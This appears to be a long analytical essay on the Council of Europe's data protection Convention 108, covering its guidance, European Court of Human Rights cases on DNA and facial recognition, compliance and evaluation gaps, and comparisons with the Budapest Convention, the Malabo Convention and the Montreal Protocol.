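Between amendments, the Council of Europe issued non-binding documents. The Committee of Ministers adopts recommendations to governments, and the Convention's committee of experts adopts guidelines. The ministers began in the 1980s with texts on particular sectors, such as police files in 1987 and employment in 1989. *Report on the application of data protection principles* (Dinant, Pérez Asinari and colleagues, 2004) then examined how the principles applied to worldwide telecommunications networks. By 2010, the Council was commissioning studies of whether its police and employment recommendations needed revising too (Council of Europe, *Background*).

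The 2010 recommendation on profiling dealt with the applicant's problem eight years before the protocol did. It defined a profile as a set of data characterising a category of people, which someone intends to apply to an individual. It said people should be able to learn the logic behind a profile, at least where it led to an automated decision, and to object to significant decisions based only on profiling, with exceptions for laws and contracts. In their 2017 guidelines on profiling under the GDPR, the EU's national regulators wrote that the regulation's definition was inspired by the recommendation, though not identical to it. They also adopted the recommendation's account of profiling in three stages: collecting data, finding correlations, and applying them to a person. In November 2021 the ministers replaced the recommendation with a version that deals with artificial intelligence and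 singles out high-risk profiling. By then the GDPR was in force, and the newer text has had less visible influence.

The 2015 recommendation on employment replaced the one from 1989 and applied the same ideas to workplaces and recruitment. The European Court of Human Rights quoted it in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employer who had read an employee's private messages.

The expert committee's January 2017 guidelines on big data addressed a conflict with the rule that a purpose must be specified before data is collected. Firms were collecting large sets of data and looking for uses afterwards. The guidelines asked controllers to assess risks to groups and society as well as to individuals, and said that people who make decisions with the help of such analysis should remain free not to follow its results. The committee's January 2019 guidelines on artificial intelligence gave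 separate advice to developers and legislators. They said developers should limit redundant or marginal data in training and monitor a model's accuracy once it is in use, and public bodies should write transparency and impact assessment into their purchasing contracts. Both texts are sensible, and the 2019 one covered most of what the retailer needed to do. But there is little evidence that either changed what a regulator or company did, and the parties have no duty to follow them or to report whether they have.

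The guidelines on facial recognition, adopted on 28 January 2021, went further than the treaty's general wording. They called for a ban on using the technology solely to determine characteristics such as a person's skin colour, religion or health, unless the law provides safeguards against discrimination. They also said that systems supposed to read emotions or personality from a face should not be used in hiring, insurance or education, and that police should use live recognition covertly only where strictly necessary to prevent an imminent and substantial threat to public security. The European Court of Human Rights set out the guidelines in a judgment two years later.

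Work on more recent texts has been slow. On 2 September 2025, the Council of Europe released its first draft guidelines on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe released draft guidelines on privacy and data protection* (2025).

The Convention 108 committee endorsed an expert report on large language models in June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee of Convention 108* (2025). A revised draft of guidelines, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), followed in May 2026. It distinguishes models from the systems that firms build around them and covers both across a lifecycle taken from the AI Convention. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026), interprets the draft as a warning that many common designs fit poorly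 with established data protection principles. The committee aimed to adopt the text at its November 2026 meeting, according to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026). That would be about four years after ChatGPT's release.

Guidelines on neuroscience, which concern data about the brain and nervous system, have taken about as long. The committee was already discussing a draft in November 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *47th Plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108* (2024). The Council of Europe's report of the June 2026 meeting shows that the committee asked for another version, again aiming to adopt it that November.

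Guidance is quicker than amending a treaty, but it can still take years, and governments can disagree about it. In June 2025, the committee adopted guidelines on exceptions for security and other public interests after what the Council of Europe called "years of discussion". The United Kingdom abstained, according to the Council of Europe's record of the meeting. The guidelines interpret Article 11 of Convention 108+, which is not yet in force.

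The committee's model contract clauses for sending data abroad have had a more practical effect. In June 2026 the committee congratulated Uruguay on becoming the second party to approve them for every data controller in the country.

### DNA records: S. and Marper v. United Kingdom

The European Court of Human Rights can enforce only the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, not Convention 108. Article 8 of the 1950 convention protects private life but does not mention data, and the Court has used Convention 108 to work out what the article requires. In *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000), about a card that the Swiss authorities kept on a businessman, the Court noted that its broad reading of private life matched Convention 108's definition of personal data.

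The most important test of that method was *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008). British police arrested S., an 11-year-old boy, in January 2001 for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. They arrested Michael Marper that March for harassing his partner, and prosecutors dropped the case after the couple reconciled. The police had taken fingerprints and DNA samples from both and refused to destroy them. The law let police indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA samples of anyone they had suspected of a recordable offence, regardless of the person's age or the outcome of the case.

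The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, unanimously found that this violated Article 8. It objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power and noted that England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to be the only jurisdictions in Europe to go so far. It also said that a state claiming to pioneer a technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance.

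The judgment cites Convention 108 in its reasoning. The Court held that fingerprints, DNA profiles and cell samples were all personal data as the Convention defines them. It drew on Article 5 for the rule that stored data must be relevant, not excessive, and kept in identifiable form no longer than necessary, and on Article 7 for protection against misuse. It cited Article 6 when it called for greater care with sensitive data, especially DNA. The 1981 list of sensitive data does not mention DNA, so the Court in effect treated genetic data as sensitive ten years before the 2018 protocol added them.

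The 1981 wording was clearly useful here, but it did not decide the case alone. The Court also cited the Council's recommendations on police files and DNA analysis, and relied heavily on its survey of practice in other European states. The judgment was binding on Britain because of the Court's authority under the 1950 convention.

### Facial recognition: Glukhin v. Russia

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison. Police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel, identified him, and arrested him at an underground station a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object".

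Glukhin said the police had used facial recognition, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him through the underground's cameras. He could not prove it, and Russian law did not oblige the police to keep a record. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account because nothing else explained how they had identified him so quickly. In July 2023 it found unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. Russian law set no real limits on when or on whom the police could use the technology, or with what safeguards. The Court called for detailed rules, with the strongest safeguards for live recognition, and considered the use of such intrusive methods against a peaceful protester incompatible with a democratic society.

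Convention 108 plays a smaller part in this judgment than in *S. and Marper*. The Court set out the Convention and the 2021 guidelines among its background materials, but it relied mainly on its own earlier rulings, including *S. and Marper*. The Convention's 1981 principles still influenced the case because the Court had built them into its reading of Article 8 fifteen years earlier, so by 2023 it had less need to rely on the Convention directly.

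### Parties without the Strasbourg court

Technology-neutral wording let a court apply a 1981 text to DNA databases without waiting for an amendment. A treaty written around "electronic data banks" would have been harder to apply. But the neutral wording did little by itself, since the Convention has no time limit for DNA records and no rule on police cameras. Judges supplied these, with help from guidance and comparisons of national practice, and states had to comply because of a different treaty.

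The drafters' 1981 commentary on Convention 108 explains that the European Convention on Human Rights was not enough as the only basis for data protection, partly because states outside the Council of Europe cannot join it. They wrote Convention 108 as a separate treaty so that those states could join. However, the strongest mechanism for keeping Convention 108 up to date turned out to belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, which those states still cannot join.

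Of the 55 parties to Convention 108, 46 are under the Strasbourg court's jurisdiction. The other nine are the eight non-European parties and Russia, which ceased to be a party to the human rights convention in September 2022. The 2018 commentary says all parties should read "national security" in light of the court's rulings, but its note on supervision of security agencies refers only to Council of Europe members. Uruguay or Senegal may choose to follow the case law, but people there cannot take a complaint against their own government to the court.

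Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay accept the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which recognised people's right to control information about themselves in a 2023 judgment against Colombia. Senegal, Tunisia and Mauritius have accepted the jurisdiction of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, but the African Charter, which that court applies, has no article on privacy. Neither court has a body of data protection rulings comparable to that of the European Court of Human Rights.

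National law therefore matters more outside Europe, and it varies even between neighbours that both joined the 1981 treaty, such as Argentina and Uruguay. Argentina's data protection law of 2000 bars courts and public authorities from basing an assessment of someone's conduct solely on a computer-generated profile, so it would not help an applicant rejected by a private retailer. Uruguay's law of 2008 covers evaluations of work performance and reliability, and lets the person affected ask for the criteria and the program used.

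## Whether states stayed in and complied

No state has ever left Convention 108. In July 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed no renunciation or termination for any of the 55 parties. By then, the parties had spent about 1,300 years combined under the Convention, counting from the day it took effect for each of them.

That is a good record, but staying in has been easy, because the 1981 text does not require regular reports or provide for inspections or a court. Forty years of membership is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it would be under a demanding treaty, since some parties may never have had reason to consider leaving. Russia is the party with the most obvious reason to leave.

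### Russia after its expulsion

The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A week later, the Council's Committee of Ministers set out the legal consequences in *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3* (2022). Russia immediately ceased to be a party to treaties open only to member states, except for the European Convention on Human Rights, which it left that September. It remained bound by treaties that non-members can join. Russia is still a party to Convention 108 because the drafters opened it to non-members in 1981.

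The resolution left the terms of Russia's participation to be settled separately for each treaty. The ministers referred the question for Convention 108 to the Consultative Committee in June 2022, and the committee dealt with it that November, according to the Council of Europe's *43rd plenary meeting for the Committee of Convention 108* (2022). Members discussed it in closed session, amended their rules of procedure and adopted terms for Russia with immediate effect, but the short report does not give the terms. The March resolution had already restricted Russia in GRECO, the Council's anti-corruption body, where it could attend only discussions of its own reports and could not vote. Russia also lost its seat on the Committee of Ministers, and with it the power to veto new accessions to Convention 108.

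Russia has meanwhile left other treaties that it could have stayed in. Its president signed a law denouncing the Criminal Law Convention on Corruption on 28 February 2023, and its membership of GRECO was due to end on 1 July, according to the Council of Europe (2024). Russia denounced the convention on national minorities later in 2023, and in September 2025 its president signed a law to leave the convention against torture. Foreign experts monitor governments under all three treaties. GRECO evaluates anti-corruption measures, an advisory committee publishes opinions on the treatment of minorities, and the torture committee visits prisons.

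Convention 108 has no such experts, which may be why Russia has not left it. The Lanzarote Convention on the sexual abuse of children is an exception to this pattern. It also has a monitoring committee, but Russia was still a party when the Council reported to the United Nations for a review held in late 2023.

Russia is still a party to Convention 108, but its membership now gives people there very little protection. The Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022) reported 2,129 rulings and settlements that Russia had not fully carried out and 17,450 applications still pending. The Strasbourg court can hear complaints only about events up to 16 September 2022, and a Russian law of June 2022 bars the authorities from carrying out judgments delivered after 15 March that year. The law therefore covers the judgment Nikolay Glukhin won in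 the facial recognition case in July 2023. If the Moscow police identified him the same way tomorrow, Russia would still owe him the protection of Convention 108, but he could not complain to the Strasbourg court.

### Files that parties kept out

A state can stay in the Convention while exempting the files it considers most sensitive. Ten parties currently use declarations under Article 3 to exclude files connected with state security, defence or state secrets.

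| Party | Excluded files |
|---|---|
| Andorra | State security; investigating and preventing crime |
| Azerbaijan | State secrets |
| Ireland | State security |
| Latvia | National security and criminal law files of public bodies |
| Malta | Public security, defence and state security |
| Moldova | State secrets, except in criminal investigations and proceedings |
| North Macedonia | National security and defence |
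| Romania | National defence and security |
| Russia | State secrets |
| Türkiye | National security, defence, and investigating and preventing crime |

Andorra's list of exclusions is unusually long and includes data about people's business and professional activity, public registers, and the rules on bank and professional secrecy, in a country where banking is a major industry.

Other exclusions are harmless or odd. Many states exclude address books and other private files, Switzerland excludes the files of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Liechtenstein excludes the work of its finance administration. None of the eight parties outside Europe has excluded anything.

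Some states have instead applied the Convention to more data. Montenegro excluded criminal records and security files in 2006 and ended the exclusion in 2011. In 2001 the United Kingdom dropped its exclusion of payrolls, accounts and public registers, except for Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. Nineteen parties have used another part of Article 3 to extend the Convention to paper files. These declarations mostly follow what national law already covered, so they are better evidence of what governments were willing to promise than of any change the treaty caused.

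A party is supposed to shorten its list of excluded files when its data protection law comes to cover a category. The Netherlands declared in 1993 that the Convention would "as yet" not apply to several files, including population registers and driving licences. Dutch data protection law has long since covered them, yet the declaration was still in the database in July 2026. The entry also names a regulator that the Netherlands replaced in 2001. Mexico's entry still named its independent data protection institute more than a year after the country abolished it. These lapses are small, but they suggest that nobody is checking whether the entries are current.

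### Disputes that nobody settles

Two declarations test the treaty more seriously because they concern whether it applies between particular members. When Azerbaijan ratified in 2010, it declared that it would not apply the Convention's rights and obligations with respect to Armenia. Armenia joined two years later and objected, mainly to Azerbaijan's account of the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh.

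Türkiye declared in 2016 that ratification did not oblige it to deal with the Republic of Cyprus, which it called "defunct". Cyprus considered the declaration void. Greece argued that it was a reservation, which Article 25 forbids. Portugal and Austria also objected. All four had a good case, at least on the text, since refusing to apply a treaty to one of its members looks like a reservation whatever the state calls it. But no body under the Convention can rule on the question, and both declarations stand.

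### What the committee can do

The 1981 text created a Consultative Committee with one representative of each party. It may propose amendments and ways to apply the Convention better, and it may give an opinion on how the Convention applies if a party asks. It cannot investigate on its own initiative, hear complaints from individuals or find a party in breach. It also cannot require information about complaints, inspections or fines, so there are no comparable figures on enforcement across the 55 parties.

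Article 20 requires the committee to meet at least every two years, but it has met more often than that. It held its 43rd plenary in November 2022 and its 50th in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026), an average of two a year. Members from outside Europe help run the committee. In 2022 it re-elected Awa Ndiaye of Senegal as its second vice-chair and Gonzalo Sosa of Uruguay to its bureau, the small group that prepares its work. This is evidence that members are engaged, but evidence that they comply is harder to find.

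What is known about breaches comes from outside courts applying other treaties or laws, on which they had the power to rule. The European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had kept the DNA of innocent people unlawfully, 21 years after Britain ratified Convention 108. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2010, Austria in 2012 and Hungary in 2014 for failing to keep their data protection regulators fully independent. All three were parties to Convention 108, whose 2001 protocol sets the same standard.

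Mexico, where there was no such court ruling, joined both the Convention and its 2001 protocol in June 2018, then abolished its independent data protection institute in 2025. The abolition is hard to reconcile with the protocol, though it does not breach the 1981 text, which requires no regulator. The committee can discuss this with Mexico's delegates, but it has no procedure for deciding whether Mexico is in breach.

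### The evaluation that has not begun

The committee has long wanted to check on parties and made following up the Convention's implementation a priority in its 2009 programme. The Council of Europe's *Information Elements on the Evaluation and Follow-up Mechanism* (2014) describes how reviews might work under the revised text. Every party would answer the same questionnaire. A working group of six members and a president would check the answers against national law, court decisions and the regulator's powers and budget, and could visit the country if the answers were not enough. The party could comment on a draft before the committee adopted it. The time allowed for these steps adds up to more than a year per country.

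Two features would have made that design less strict. If a party fell short, the committee would first offer advice and expert help. Each party would also be reviewed only once every ten years, which is slow for a treaty on computers. A country reviewed in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, would not have been reviewed again until 2031.

The secretariat later proposed starting with a lighter review. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the First Round of Evaluation under Convention 108+* plans a general review of the first 38 parties as soon as the 2018 protocol takes effect, using a questionnaire and public material such as legislation, court decisions and regulators' reports. The review would still examine what resources regulators have and whether the law works in practice. That follows the commentary to the 2018 protocol, in which the Council of Europe calls effective application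 "of crucial importance" and says that regulators and remedies should count in judging it. The Council of Europe's slides, *Convention 108+ evaluation*, add that the committee could adopt negative as well as positive opinions on parties and send them to the ministers.

None of this can start until four more states ratify the protocol. No existing party appears to have had even a trial review. The Council of Europe's draft programme for 2026 to 2029 still lists the rules of procedure and the method for the first round among the documents to be discussed.

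Countries outside the treaty are in some ways examined more closely than those inside it, because nobody is required to review a country again once it has joined. Experts have evaluated Costa Rica for accession. Brazil announced that a preliminary evaluation of its law against Convention 108+ had begun, and Ecuador spoke of its commitment to accede, according to the Council of Europe's *65th meeting of the Bureau of the Committee of Convention 108*. The meeting took place in Paris on 18 and 19 March 2026 (National Centre for the Personal Data Protection of Moldova, 2026).

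### Senegal and Uruguay before and after

If joining the Convention changes what states do, the change should be easiest to see in countries not bound by EU law. Senegal and Uruguay are good test cases because both have belonged for about a decade or more and take an active part in the committee.

| | Senegal | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|
| General data protection law | January 2008 | August 2008 |
| Regulator | Commission created in 2008, at work from about the end of 2013 | Unit created in 2008 inside the government's digital agency |
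| Largest fine under that law | 100 million CFA francs (about €150,000) | 500,000 indexed units (very roughly US$80,000) |
| Accession | August 2016 | April 2013 |
| Main legal change since | Replacement law in preparation for several years | Stronger duties in 2018, with detailed rules in 2020 |

Both countries already had a data protection law, a regulator and the power to fine when they joined, so accession did not create any of these. Uruguay's regulator had been running for about four years and Senegal's for less than three. Senegal's had started work nearly six years after the law, which had no working regulator to enforce it until then.

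In October 2018, after Uruguay had joined the Convention, its parliament extended the country's data protection law to some foreign companies, required organisations to report data breaches, and made many of them appoint a data protection officer. A decree of February 2020 gave them 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach. The Convention's 1981 text required none of this. The new duties closely resemble those in the GDPR, which had taken effect in May 2018, and Uruguay had an EU adequacy decision to protect. The duties also made it easier for Uruguay to ratify the 2018 protocol in 2021, so the Convention may have contributed to the changes, but most of them cannot be attributed to it. Brazil, which has never been a party, passed a GDPR-style law two months before Uruguay's parliament acted.

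Senegal kept its basic data protection law unchanged after joining the convention, and years later the government was still drafting a replacement. Its data protection commission did gain contacts, training and a place in the meetings in Strasbourg. Laws and membership lists don't show whether Senegal's companies and ministries handle personal data better than they did in 2016.

The clearest effects of the Convention came before states joined it. Britain passed its 1984 Act partly to ratify, as ministers told parliament at the time. Türkiye passed its first general law weeks before ratifying, though much of the pressure came from the EU's visa conditions. Burkina Faso rewrote its law to meet the Convention's standard and enacted the new version in March 2021, but never became a party. In November 2022, about eight months after the country's invitation to accede would have run out, the Convention's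 committee admitted its regulator as an observer. A study that compared members with non-members would make the treaty look less effective, because it would treat Burkina Faso's improvement as a non-member's.

### What statistical studies of treaties have found

No large statistical study has isolated the effect of Convention 108, so the nearest evidence comes from other treaties, mostly on human rights. That evidence is mixed, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

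In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the American law professor Oona Hathaway used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years to rate their conduct on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally behaved better than those that had not. But after she controlled for other influences, such as wealth, war and democracy, she found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better conduct, and several whose ratification seemed to be associated with worse conduct.

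She argued that a government wins praise as soon as it ratifies a treaty but, because monitoring is weak, faces few consequences for breaking it. Some governments may ratify to relieve pressure for real change. Her explanation fits the Convention well, given its lack of checks. But governments have less to hide about data protection than about torture, and they get less praise for joining a data protection treaty.

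Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties* (2003) that governments often change their laws before ratifying, which makes ratification a poor date from which to measure a treaty's effect. They added that abuses may look more common after ratification because more people report them. Christopher Fariss later tested the reporting problem in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) and argued that monitors had grown stricter, so that the same conduct earned a worse rating in 2000 than in 1980. After he corrected for this, ratifying the convention against torture was associated with more respect for people's physical safety, not less. This greatly weakens Hathaway's most surprising result, though it does not establish that the treaty caused the improvement.

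Beth Simmons, a political scientist, was more hopeful. She argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties work mainly through domestic politics. Ratification puts a subject on the national agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court and gives campaigners a promise to hold the government to. She tested this on civil rights, women's rights, torture and children's rights, using statistical methods meant to separate the effect of ratifying from states' reasons for ratifying. She found the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor dictatorships. Stable democracies had less to change, and in dictatorships people could not safely use the treaties. Eric Posner, a sceptic about human rights law, replied in 2012 that the gains were modest and limited to some rights in some places.

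If Simmons is right, Convention 108 should matter most in countries such as Senegal, Moldova or Georgia, and least in Sweden or Azerbaijan. The argument is weakest where it relies on people mobilising, because they march about torture and elections but seldom about the retention of customer records. Pressing governments to comply would therefore fall to regulators, a few lawyers and journalists.

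For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties in many fields and pooled the results of the 82 that met a higher standard. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Among the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in the less successful fields more effective. Reporting and oversight arrangements did not.

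That evidence suggests that the 1981 text, which has no enforcement, would achieve little, and that Convention 108+, whose committee will review and make recommendations, would not achieve much more. But the finding is probably too broad to settle the matter for one treaty. An average over so many subjects hides a lot of variation, most of the underlying studies are observational, and a treaty whose benefits arrive through national courts decades later may be counted as a failure.

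### States that would have complied anyway

Selection complicates all these studies, because states choose which treaties to join, and those that already do what a treaty requires have the least to lose by joining. Suppose 40 of 100 countries protect personal data well. Thirty of those 40 join a treaty, along with ten of the other 60, and the treaty changes no country's behaviour. Then 75 per cent of members would protect data well, compared with 17 per cent of non-members. The treaty would seem to have caused this 58-point gap, but it would come entirely from which countries joined.

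Political scientists had this argument over a rule of the International Monetary Fund, under which governments agree not to restrict payments for trade. Simmons found in 2000 that states that accepted the rule kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that most of the apparent effect came from the kind of state that accepts the rule, so the commitment screened governments more than it constrained them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that had accepted the rule with otherwise similar states that had not, and still found a substantial effect. The researchers' conclusions depended on their methods, even with good data on a precise rule.

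Convention 108 has worse data and a stronger selection problem, because a state needs a data protection law before the treaty can take effect there. Members are therefore bound to look better on paper than non-members. Comparing each country before and after it joined instead understates the treaty's effect, because it misses whatever the government did to qualify.

A better test would compare similar countries that did and did not apply, starting several years before the applications, and would measure what regulators and companies did as well as what the statutes required. The Faroe Islands offer a small version of this test, because Denmark kept them out of the Convention but they still gained an EU adequacy decision. One territory with fewer than 60,000 people and close ties to Denmark is limited evidence, but it shows that good data protection can develop without the treaty.

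## How similar treaties fared

Only eight states outside Europe have joined Convention 108, and its revision has gone eight years without entering into force. Both look like failures, but other treaties suggest that only the low non-European membership is unusual.

### The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime

The closest comparison is the *Convention on Cybercrime*, also a Council of Europe treaty, which opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. Like Convention 108, it admits states from anywhere. Its members agree to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. The preamble calls this "a common criminal policy". The treaty needed five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and entered into force on 1 July 2004.

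The Convention on Cybercrime had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* lists two later accessions, by Seychelles in September and Kazakhstan in October, which bring the total to 84. Every member of the Council of Europe has joined except Ireland, which has only signed. The other 39 parties include the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Nigeria.

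The Council of Europe's *Milestones* and the organisation's lists of parties show when these outsiders joined.

| Period | Outsiders joining the Budapest Convention | Outsiders joining Convention 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2010 | 1 | 0 |
| 2011–2015 | 7 | 1 |
| 2016–2021 | 13 | 7 |
| 2022 to October 2026 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 8 |

Countries outside the Council of Europe were slow to join both Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention. The United States ratified the Budapest Convention in 2006 and was still its only party from outside the Council at the end of 2010. After that, the pace of accessions kept rising, while accessions to Convention 108 stopped in 2019.

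The rules for joining do not explain the difference. As under Convention 108, a country that wants to join the Budapest Convention writes to the Secretary General, waits for an invitation and then has five years to use it. But all existing parties must agree, including those outside Europe, so more governments can block a newcomer than under Convention 108.

Six countries that have shown official interest in both treaties have joined only the Budapest Convention. Brazil, the Philippines and Kazakhstan are observers on Convention 108's committee, and Costa Rica, Ghana and Ecuador have considered acceding to it. A country's distance from Strasbourg, legal system and form of government are the same for both treaties, so none of these can fully explain why the six joined one and not the other.

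However, a country that fails to finish joining one treaty can also fail to finish joining the other. Burkina Faso let its invitation to the Budapest Convention lapse in December 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), more than two years after it missed its chance to join Convention 108.

### Evidence from abroad as a reason to join

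The Budapest Convention's reach is usually attributed to the help it gives governments in obtaining evidence held in other countries. Suppose a fraudster's messages to a victim in Almaty passed through a server in Germany. The company running the server may delete its connection records within weeks, long before a diplomatic request gets an answer. Once the Convention takes effect for Kazakhstan in February 2027, a Kazakh officer can ask Germany's 24-hour contact point to have the records preserved. Germany must then keep them for at least 60 days, which gives Kazakhstan time to send a formal request. A German authority decides under German law whether to hand them over.

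Kazakh ministers made this argument at home. When parliament passed the ratification bill on 30 September 2026, the deputy interior minister, Sanzhar Adilov, spoke of preserving data quickly, seizing electronic evidence and obtaining traffic records (Тастанова, 2026, *По цифровому следу*, in the newspaper *Vremya*). The government deposited its accession two weeks later.

Any country can model its own law on the Budapest Convention, but copying the text does not bring the treaty's help from foreign police. More than 164 countries have used the treaty as a guide, according to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*. If that figure includes all 46 Council members, about a third of the non-members that drew on the treaty have joined it. The same rough calculation for Convention 108, using Greenleaf's 2019 count of countries with privacy laws, gives less than a tenth. Something beyond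 the text attracts states to the Budapest Convention, and help from foreign police is the most obvious candidate.

At least two other explanations are possible. A cybercrime treaty gives a government new powers, while a data protection treaty restricts what its ministries may do, so interior ministers may push for the first and resist the second. Money may also matter. The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a document written to attract members, says that states which ask to join may get priority for training. An office in Bucharest has run that training since 2014, and 31 of the 39 states from outside the Council joined in 2016 or later. Because the service, the new powers and the training came together, the dates can't show which of them led states to join.

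Outside evaluation does not seem to have deterred states from joining the Budapest Convention. Its committee began to assess how parties apply the treaty in 2012, and nearly all the parties from outside the Council of Europe joined after that. Fear of evaluation under Convention 108+ may therefore matter less than it seems, though police officials reviewing each other's search powers are probably gentler than a committee examining security services would be. The Budapest Convention also permits some reservations, whereas Convention 108 forbids them all. New Zealand made two when it joined in 2025, one of which lets it withhold a surveillance power in less serious cases.

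Despite the convention's popularity, its committee lacks a secure budget. The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) notes that the committee's work relies on voluntary contributions and that the project supporting it would run out of money by January 2027.

### The slow Second Protocol

Governments have not rushed to ratify the Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol, which suggests that offering them a useful service is not enough to make them act. The protocol lets police order a company in another country to reveal who holds an account, without first going through that country's government. Police can also ask a foreign registrar directly who registered a web domain, and they get a faster channel in emergencies.

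The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* needs five ratifications to enter into force. Twenty-two states signed it on the opening day, 12 May 2022. By 12 November 2025 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it, both in 2023, and 49 others had signed. Hungary ratified in February 2026 and Costa Rica in April. In early October 2026 it still had only four ratifications among 52 signatories.

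The revision of Convention 108 gathered ratifications much faster than the Second Protocol. It received its fifth after 20 months, and by the time it was as old as the Second Protocol was in October 2026, it had at least 20 ratifications. It remains out of force only because Article 37 requires 38.

Some of the delay comes from the work the Second Protocol requires. Governments have to let foreign prosecutors give orders to companies on their territory, and then decide who will supervise those orders. Hungary attached ten declarations to its ratification to settle such questions as which office must receive a copy of each foreign order, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Between 30 and 40 countries were changing their laws to fit the protocol at the end of 2025, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global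 adoption of cybercrime laws*, so several may ratify at around the same time.

EU members also have less to gain than others, because Article 15 lets them use EU law among themselves and the EU adopted its own rules on electronic evidence in 2023. They would gain most from easier access to American companies, but the United States has signed without ratifying. Each government can reasonably wait for the others, much as it could with the 2018 protocol.

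Article 14 of the Second Protocol (UK government, 2022) limits how long police may keep data they receive under the protocol, gives people a right of access, requires independent oversight, and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A party may suspend transfers to another that seriously breaks these rules. Japan, which has stayed out of Convention 108, accepted these rules when it ratified the protocol, and the United States has signed it. The rules cover only evidence exchanged under the protocol, but they suggest that some governments will accept data protection duties in exchange for something they want.

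A rival treaty now offers a similar service to more countries. Russia, which never joined the Budapest Convention, proposed a United Nations convention against cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries have signed it but only three of the required 40 have ratified it. The convention opened for signature only in October 2025, so the low number of ratifications is not yet surprising.

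### The African Union's Malabo Convention

The African Union adopted its own data protection treaty, the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, in June 2014 in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. To enter into force, the treaty needed 15 ratifications from the Union's 55 members. Senegal deposited the first in August 2016, nine days before it joined Convention 108. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, and the treaty entered into force 30 days later, almost nine years after its adoption.

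São Tomé and Príncipe became the 16th party to the African Union's Malabo Convention in February 2024, and there were still 16 parties that July. Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified, while Egypt, Kenya and Ethiopia had not signed. The delay cannot be blamed on countries outside Africa, and sharing a region did not lead to quick ratification.

One reason may be that the treaty covers electronic commerce, personal data and cybersecurity together. A government must be ready to legislate on all three, and to create an independent data protection authority, before it can comply. The treaty also offers little immediate help with investigations. It encourages members to make mutual assistance agreements but has no equivalent of the Budapest Convention's procedure for preserving data.

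Almost as many African states have joined the Budapest Convention as the African Union's own Malabo Convention. Fourteen are now parties to Budapest, and 13 of them joined after the African Union adopted the Malabo text. This supports the service explanation, though training from the Council of Europe's office in Bucharest may also have helped. It also counts against the idea that African states avoid treaties drafted in Strasbourg.

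### Updating a treaty without new ratifications

Slow ratification does less harm if a treaty can change without it. Convention 108, the Budapest Convention and its Second Protocol all require every party to accept an amendment before it takes effect. The Budapest committee has instead issued guidance notes explaining how the 2001 wording covers botnets, ransomware and other newer methods. The committee was also due to receive a study of artificial intelligence and cybercrime in October 2026. Guidance notes cannot add duties, and a protocol adds them only for the states that join it. Only 38 parties have joined the protocol on racist and xenophobic material online.

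Two treaties on chemicals let their members change certain duties for everyone at once.

**The Montreal Protocol.** This 1987 treaty limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Panels of experts review the science, environmental effects, technology and costs at least every four years. Based on these reviews, any party can propose a tighter limit or an earlier deadline for a chemical the treaty already controls. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The change, known as an adjustment, binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the official notice.

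The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, the gases then common in fridges and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 required them to stop altogether by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. Both changes became binding without any parliament having to approve a new treaty.

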